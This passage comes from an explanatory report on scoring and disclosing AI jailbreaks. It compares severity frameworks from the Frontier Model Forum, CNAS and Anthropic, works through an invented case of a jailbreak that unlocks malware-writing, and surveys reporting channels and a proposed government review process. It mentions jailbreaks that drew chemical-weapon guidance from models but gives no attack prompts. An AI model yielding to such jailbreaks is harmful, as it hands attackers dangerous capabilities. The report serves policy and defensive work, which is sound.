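By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain and therefore rate CJS-0. An official who believed it unlocked Mythos-level abilities would score it much higher. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen where they disagreed, but they would still have needed an independent comparison of the models to settle the question.

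The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Adding severity and likelihood gives a final rating from low to critical, within limits set by the capability gain. A zero means that a developer should handle the jailbreak under its ordinary policies and standard security ratings, though the jailbreak may still be harmful.

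CNAS had proposed its own criteria in June, during the suspension. The three schemes ask much the same questions.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
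| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Does it work over long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Depth |

CNAS's extra criterion is useful because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail over a long task. An earlier scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, also accounts for how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, which none of the three schemes in the table scores separately. A technique that works on ten companies' models is harder to contain than one that works on a single model.

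#### An invented case

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that lets a model discover vulnerabilities and write malware as well as it could with no safeguards. The jailbreak took a huge token budget to find and needs constant expert guidance to use. On the Forum's criteria, it scores 3 for capability gain, because the model performs as if it were unrestricted, and 3 for scope, because it works for two unrelated kinds of attack. It scores 0 for both measures of ease.

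The next table follows the scores as circumstances change, with simple addition for the total.

| Criterion | When the researcher reports it | After somebody publishes it | Once freely available models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

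Publication makes the jailbreak more urgent, although the technique is the same. In the last column the total returns to 6, but the jailbreak no longer gives attackers anything new. Capability gain therefore has to limit the final rating, because simply adding the scores would give an obsolete jailbreak the same rating as a dangerous new one that few people could use.

A moving baseline can also let ratings fall while the total danger grows. If several developers release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what the others offer. Assessors therefore need to track the baseline itself as well as how much each jailbreak adds to it.

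The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and will accept comments until 21 December 2026.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

These scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps security teams decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a security problem can never be fully solved, people need a standard way to discuss its severity.

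A software flaw is often a specific mistake in the code, so the maker can correct it and check that the old attack fails, but customers may take months to install the update. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can protect all its users at once by changing a classifier on its own servers.

However, a jailbreak often is not caused by a faulty line of code. As CNAS explains, a model learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples, and never learns it perfectly. Training on a reported jailbreak corrects the boundary near those examples, but a different version of the jailbreak may still work. Automated attacks such as the one AISI announced in February make these versions easier to find.

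Experts disagree about how many jailbreaks a repair can block. Google has said that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol partly support both views, since they stopped a known jailbreak but AISI still expected to find similar ones.

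A repair is also harder to check in a model, because testers have to measure how often an attack still works. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimated the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical weapon at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Anyone who reports a jailbreak as fixed should state the remaining success rate and the number of attempts it is based on.

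### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, waits up to a few months for a repair and then publishes, so no company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has received such reports, worked with all the affected companies and published advisories once repairs were ready.

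Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI has nothing comparable. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave leads FAR.AI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google instead directs people to feedback buttons and forms in its products, but these offer no way to describe a jailbreak method. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they accept into a programme. Those researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement that can keep their findings secret even after the company fixes the flaw. The agreement may also prevent them from warning another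 company whose model has the same weakness.

The developers themselves also rate the reports, often by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives them a reason to understate severity, because a confirmed universal jailbreak damages a company's reputation. Fear of lawsuits may discourage a company from acknowledging a report at all, because a record of the danger would be evidence that the company knew about it.

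Anthropic's new channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids several of these problems. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The channel does not pay for findings, and it does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure after the suspension rather than to the size of the risks.

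Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to cover full prompts and harmful outputs but to let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. This distinction matters more for jailbreaks than for many software flaws, because a working prompt may be all an attacker needs. They also ask developers to publish their rating criteria, accept reports all year and share data on jailbreaks with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, the forum has had an agreement for sharing such information since March 2025, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much its members use it.

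For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would rate every report by the same standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. It would then help the researcher publish and would release statistics on how long each developer took. In July 2026, university researchers released an early version of part of this proposal, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond.

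### A standing government process

CNAS proposes a similar role for CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. After receiving a jailbreak report, they would reproduce the jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide what the public could safely learn about it.

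The response would depend on the rating. A developer might only have to fix the specific weakness or strengthen its safeguards more broadly. In more serious cases, the government could limit access to users with verified identities or cut off public access. It could also help likely targets improve their defences, which would reduce the harm even if the jailbreak kept working.

Anthropic has promised some of what this would require. It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These are voluntary commitments by one company, and Anthropic says binding rules should apply equally to all leading developers.

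A standing process would also have to be fast. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence on Fable 5. In that time, an attacker could do considerable damage with a serious jailbreak, and users could lose two weeks of work if the model were shut down over a trivial one. CNAS's plan bases the response on the assessed severity, so officials would still need a rule for what to do until the assessment is complete. They could, for example, restrict only the disputed kind of request, as Anthropic's new classifier eventually did, and leave the rest of the model available.
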